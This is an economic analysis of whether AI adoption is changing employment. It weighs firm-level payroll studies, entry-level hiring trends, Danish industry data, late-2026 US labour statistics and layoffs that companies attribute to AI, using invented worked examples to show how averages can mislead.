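They also point out that a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and for a year employers hire nobody and lay nobody off. The 100 people who were 25 turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by 25%, from 400 to 300. Older groups are refilled from the group below, so only the youngest group gets smaller, even though employers treated all ages alike. In line with this, Iscenko and Curto Millet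 found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel.

The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accepted that interest rates affect overall employment but argued that they do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. In the August revision, adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates leaves the gap at 18 points, and leaving out technology firms barely reduces it.

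That adjustment is weaker than it looks, because its measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. The authors acknowledge that it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger's separate check is more reassuring about their own result. They found that between 2015 and 2021, junior employment at the firms that later adopted AI had not reacted more strongly to unexpected interest-rate changes than at other firms.

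Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely more on what happened after November 2022. By then, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, which had boomed during the pandemic relative to the least exposed, was back to its 2018–2019 position. It then kept falling relative to the least exposed for more than three years, even after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall. The end of the pandemic boom alone would not explain that. On the point about ageing, they report a similar pattern among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where many people start work earlier.

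A single, lasting drop in hiring could produce a decline this long. If hiring of young people fell in spring 2022 and stayed low, the 22-to-25 group would keep shrinking for about four years, until everyone hired before the drop had turned 26. That would be around spring 2026, close to the end of the data. Someone who blames interest rates would still have to explain why hiring did not recover when rates fell. Further widening of the gap in 2027 would be hard to attribute to a single drop in 2022.

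Iscenko and Curto Millet are right that generative AI can't explain how the slowdown started. Their argument is weaker for the years since, because the gap has persisted while firms have had much better AI tools. Remote work is another possible cause, since it may make beginners harder to train. Researchers who studied online profiles found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for it made little difference to their payroll results. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results also point to causes other than AI.

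### How junior jobs can rise at some firms and fall in an occupation

Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2025 finding by Lisa Simon, who co-wrote the Ramp-Revelio study, that advertisements for entry-level jobs had dropped by more than 35% since January 2023, with the steepest falls in roles highly exposed to AI. The drop is compatible with the 12% gain at heavy adopters, as an invented example shows. In it, ten small firms use AI heavily and ten large firms use it lightly or not at all.

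| | Junior programmers before | Junior programmers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small firms | 50 (5 each) | 60 (6 each) | +20% |
| Ten large firms | 1,000 (100 each) | 900 (90 each) | −10% |
| All twenty firms | 1,050 | 960 | −8.6% |

A study of only the small firms would correctly report that junior employment rose by 20%. A study that weighted all twenty firms equally would report an average rise of 5%. A payroll company that counted the programmers would find 90 fewer. For graduates looking for a first job, that means ten more places at the small firms and 100 fewer at the large ones.

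The study's 12% figure is relative to firms that had not yet adopted, so it does not necessarily mean that the small firms grew. For example, junior staff could have fallen by 5% at heavy adopters and by 15% at firms that had not yet adopted (0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12).

Some graduates may be going to small firms instead of large ones. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a theoretical paper, Ide mentions anecdotal reports that smaller firms are hiring graduates they used to struggle to attract. If so, part of the heavy adopters' gain could come from a better supply of applicants, since a start-up can fill junior jobs more easily when large employers stop recruiting. Revelio's career histories list each person's employers in order, so they could show whether heavy adopters' new juniors come from the universities and internships that used to lead to large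 companies.

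## Does growth at heavy AI users mean more jobs overall?

The Ramp-Revelio study measured growth at individual firms, so it can't show whether total employment rose or fell. When a start-up hires a graduate whom a bank would once have hired, the start-up grows but the economy has no more jobs than before. The heavy adopters in the study also employ too few people to change national employment much. The national figures for late 2026 show no large loss of jobs to AI, but they are too imprecise to rule out a loss of a few percent in the occupations that use AI most.

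### How firms can grow while jobs disappear elsewhere

Suppose ten start-ups with 27 employees each use AI to build payroll software, and they take customers from an older company with 2,000 employees. The older company needed 30 people to serve those customers, but the start-ups need only 20. The start-ups grow from 270 employees to 290 in total (7.4%), and the older company shrinks to 1,970 (1.5%). The average growth rate across the eleven firms is 6.6%, even though they employ ten fewer people in total.

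The average is misleading because it weights every firm equally, as the Ramp-Revelio estimates do. The study's main result would leave out the older company's losses unless that company later became a heavy adopter.

Companies can grow without taking business from rivals. The start-ups might, for example, sell to shops that used to do payroll on paper. If software gets cheaper, customers also have more money to spend on other things, which can create jobs at businesses that have nothing to do with AI. The study has no data on sales or customers, so it can't separate new business from business taken from competitors.

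Heavy AI users may also hire people who already have jobs, in which case the effect on total employment depends on whether their old employers replace them. If a start-up recruits a programmer from a bank and the bank leaves her post empty, total employment stays the same. If the bank replaces her, and each employer that loses someone as a result does the same, total employment rises by one when somebody without a job is hired. Kharazian and colleagues could use Revelio's career histories to check how many of the heavy adopters' recruits left other firms, and whether those firms refilled the jobs.

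Suppliers can lose work too. A firm that drafts its contracts with AI may pay its lawyers for fewer hours, much as some of Ramp's customers stopped paying freelancers. Some heavy adopters may also sell products that let their customers manage with fewer people. If a start-up hires five engineers to build a telephone assistant for dentists, and 50 dental practices then each do without a part-time receptionist, the product has created five jobs and eliminated 50 part-time ones.

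### The study's gain amounts to about 4,500 jobs

Multiplying the number of firms in each group by their average headcount gives a rough idea of the scale.

| Group | Workers | Share of the sample's workers | Estimated change in headcount | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-intensity adopters | 44,000 | 1.8% | +10.2% | +4,500 |
| Low-intensity adopters | 768,000 | 31% | −0.6% | −4,600 |
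| Never-adopters | 1,655,000 | 67% | no estimate | no estimate |

The firms in the sample employ about 2.5 million people, fewer than 2% of them at heavy adopters. A 10.2% gain at heavy adopters is about 4,500 jobs. Light adopters employ 17 times as many people, so a 0.6% fall in their employment would cancel that gain.

This illustrates the scale and is not evidence that adopters as a whole gained nothing. The estimate for light adopters is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from a loss of about 28,000 jobs to a gain of about 20,000. The interval for heavy adopters is a gain of about 2,500 to 6,700 jobs. So even if the study is right about heavy adopters, the total for all adopters is very uncertain and could be a gain or a loss. The calculation also assumes that employment at large and small firms in each group changed by the same percentage, but the paper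 does not report whether it did. Kharazian and colleagues could produce a proper estimate by weighting each firm by its number of employees.

Losses at rival firms would be hard to detect. If all 4,500 jobs had come from the never-adopters in the sample, those firms would have lost 0.3% of their staff, or one worker for every three or four firms. Revelio's headcounts could not reliably show a change that small, and many of the heavy adopters' real competitors are probably not Ramp customers, so they would not be in the sample.

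Even if every heavy adopter eventually reached the 57% gap estimated for month 24, which is unlikely, the difference would be only about 25,000 jobs, or 1% of the sample's workforce. The national effect could be many times larger because other firms also use AI heavily, but a sample of Ramp's customers can't show how many such firms there are.

### Whole industries

Industry totals avoid part of the problem because they don't change when a customer or worker moves between two firms in the same industry. Bonin and colleagues used Danish data to estimate how much AI adoption had affected employment beyond the adopting firms. Small adopters had fallen well behind their earlier growth, but the economists found that the shrinking adopters employ too few people to noticeably change total employment.

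Danish industries with more AI-exposed work lost employment. Bonin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of this decline to AI adopters shrinking more than other firms in the same industry. They attribute the other three quarters to exposed industries having more shrinking firms, whether or not those firms use AI.

An invented example shows how such a split can work. Suppose employment in advertising falls by 4% relative to employment in plumbing. AI adopters employ a fifth of advertising workers, and these firms shrink by 5 percentage points more than other advertising firms. Their extra decline accounts for one point (0.2 × 5) of the industry's fall, or a quarter of the total. The other three points come from a decline common to adopters and non-adopters.

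AI could still have caused some of the shared decline. If clients start writing their own advertisements with a chatbot, every ad agency loses work, including those that have never bought AI. An agency that loses clients to a rival with better AI tools would also appear in the data as a shrinking non-adopter. Or the whole decline could have another cause that hurts exposed industries, such as weak demand after a boom. The calculation puts an upper limit only on the part of the decline that came from adopters doing worse than their peers, so AI's full effect could be larger.

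The Danish total could also change soon. The economists followed firms that first used AI in 2023, when 15% of surveyed firms used it, and by 2025 that share had risen to 43%. The later adopters employ enough people that the national figures would change if these firms shrank as the early ones did.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) looked for a similar pattern across 198 US industries by testing whether occupations that consist mainly of carrying out work, rather than judging it, lost more employment in industries that already had more AI specialists. Between 2022 and 2025 they did not, and the small difference between industries within the same sector could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.234). However, the paper measured AI use by 2016 staffing, which may be a poor guide to which industries have since bought language models. Across broad sectors, AI use was also so closely correlated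 with cloud computing (0.92) that no comparison could separate the two.

### US employment in late 2026

The US job market grew slowly through the autumn. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), employers added 165,000 jobs in October, compared with an average of 48,000 a month over the previous year. Unemployment was 4.1% and had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March.

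November was worse, with employers cutting 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, although unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Daily News' *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026) reported that the Labor Department also cut its September and October figures by 78,000 jobs, leaving about 147,000 for the two months combined. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the stall to high interest rates and inflation. One month's figure is weak evidence, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it exceeds about 122,000.

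The sector figures fit neither an AI jobs boom nor an AI jobs collapse. The Information sector, where heavy adopters' gains were clearest, lost about 33,000 jobs nationally from August to October, according to figures published in November. Professional and business services, which also include many firms that use AI, added 108,000 over the same period. The loss in Information does not contradict the study, because small software firms can grow while larger companies in the sector cut more jobs than they add. But the heavy adopters' 13.4% gain did not produce overall growth in the sector during those months.

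SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. If AI had put many exposed workers out of work, the increase should be clearly larger in the most exposed group. SIEPR concludes that AI has probably had little effect on total employment so far, though it may have contributed to the difficult job market for recent graduates.

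This comparison can miss people who have never had a job. Statisticians usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so someone looking for a first job isn't counted in any occupation. In October, 778,000 of the country's 7.1 million unemployed people were new to the labour force. Slower hiring of young workers in exposed occupations could therefore seriously harm them without raising the exposed group's unemployment rate.

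Most firms also report little effect. SIEPR cites Census data in which only 5% of firms said AI had affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity. AI use is nonetheless common. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), cited by Kharazian and colleagues, surveyed executives in four countries and found that about 69% of firms actively used AI. A similar US survey put the share at about 78% in November 2025.

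Total employment can change even if as many firms report gains as losses, for the same reason as in the payroll example. If a hundred small firms each add two people and a hundred large ones each cut fifty, the survey counts as many firms gaining jobs as losing them, but there are 4,800 fewer jobs. Executives also have to guess how many people they would have employed without AI. They probably know when they have eliminated a department because of it, but they may not notice when they have lost customers because of a rival's AI.

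### How large a loss could these figures miss?

In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption of the broader labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to TechRepublic's *Study: ChatGPT Hasn't Upended the US Job Market…Yet*. Several other studies have found no clear difference in employment between occupations with more and less AI exposure. Such null results can mean that AI had no effect, or that the data were too imprecise to detect one.

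Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large an effect could have gone undetected. They started from surveys of employed Americans aged 18 to 64, who between late 2024 and mid-2026 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. An employer can use saved time to produce more or to employ fewer people. Meng and Chen used the extreme case, in which all the saved time turns into lower employment, as their benchmark.

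Their model has this form:

change in log employment = −q × share of work time done with AI

The number q measures how strongly employment responds to each unit of AI time. In the benchmark, q is about 0.36, because an hour of AI use saves about 0.36 hours of work. If workers in an occupation spend 10% of their time using AI, they save about 3.6% of their working hours. Employment would fall by the same percentage if employers converted all of that saving into job cuts.

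Meng and Chen then repeated the Budget Lab's comparison with government household survey data and found that its margin of error allows a q of up to 0.39. For the same occupation, the null result therefore rules out a fall of more than about 3.9%, but not the full 3.6%. In a second comparison, based on a study by Bharat Chandar, the limit was 0.45 and the benchmark 0.35. Neither null result rules out that employers turned every hour saved into lower employment.

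Across the country's 163.6 million employed people, the benchmark of 1.4% to 2.2% of time saved would equal 2.3 million to 3.6 million jobs. Nobody has shown that such a loss happened, and the figure leaves out any jobs that AI created elsewhere. But "no detectable effect" could mean anything from no loss to one that would matter a great deal to the people affected.

The null results rule out more drastic claims. Both limits are far below what they would be if employment fell by as much as the share of work done with AI. In that case, q would be about 1, and the example occupation would shrink by roughly 10%.

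Meng and Chen's conclusion depends on some uncertain steps. They assume that the time workers spend using AI rises in proportion to their occupation's measured exposure, and they made several choices about method after seeing the results. In the Budget Lab comparison, the limit of 0.39 is so close to the benchmark of 0.36 that a modest change in method could reverse the conclusion. But even if it reversed narrowly, the data would still be compatible with employers having turned most of the saved time into job cuts.

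### What do layoffs blamed on AI show?

Kharazian and colleagues advise readers to be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI, as more companies are doing. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (*Challenger Report*, 2026) put the total for November at 75,321, up 71% from October.

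Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than a year earlier. The total since 2023, when the firm began tracking AI as a separate reason, is 214,218.

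Technology companies no longer dominate the list. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans by 2030 to cut 20% to 30% of the workforce that makes and delivers its products. Market and economic conditions remained the most common reason overall, accounting for a third of November's cuts.

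Announced job cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. More than half of the fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92%, so the overall fall is weaker evidence against an AI jobs crisis than it looks. Cuts announced by technology companies rose by 16%.

An announcement shows that a company plans to cut jobs and what reason it gives in public, but it doesn't show that AI can do the work. SIEPR notes that some companies seem to be correcting for hiring too many people after the pandemic, and that others want to free up cash to invest in AI. In the second case, AI led to the layoffs because companies wanted money to invest in it, not because it took over anyone's tasks. Announcements also leave out hiring, and a plan that runs to 2030 may change several times before then.

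The count can also be too low, because a company that stops replacing people who resign has nothing to announce. Managers at many of the companies Anthropic interviewed described cutting back this way.

These are good reasons to be cautious about what chief executives say, but none comes from the Ramp-Revelio data, which mostly cover much smaller firms. To test a chief executive's claim, researchers would have to find out which jobs the company cut, whether its AI systems now do that work, and whether its output declined.

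The study's 4,500 extra jobs can't be subtracted from the AI-related job cuts announced in 2026, which are about 31 times as large. The total for cuts counts those planned across the country and excludes hiring, while the study's figure is a net gain among some of Ramp's customers. The announced cuts equal less than 0.1% of all employed Americans.

### Customer service work outside the firm

Customer service jobs could easily increase at firms that adopt AI while decreasing elsewhere. Heavy adopters had 6.3% more customer service staff than the comparison firms, but that is a small number of people. If a tenth of the heavy adopters' employees worked in customer service, which is only a guess, the gain would be about 280 jobs across all 1,664 firms.

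A 27-person software company often answers its own customers' questions, and may need another person to answer them if it gains customers. Banks, airlines and phone companies often pay outside call centres, many of them in other countries, to handle their calls.

If AI replaces some of that outside work, the lost jobs might not show up in a study of the firms that bought the AI. For example, a bank that answers half its calls with a chatbot can cut its contract with an outside call centre without laying off any of its own employees. The jobs are lost at the call centre, which may never have paid for AI.
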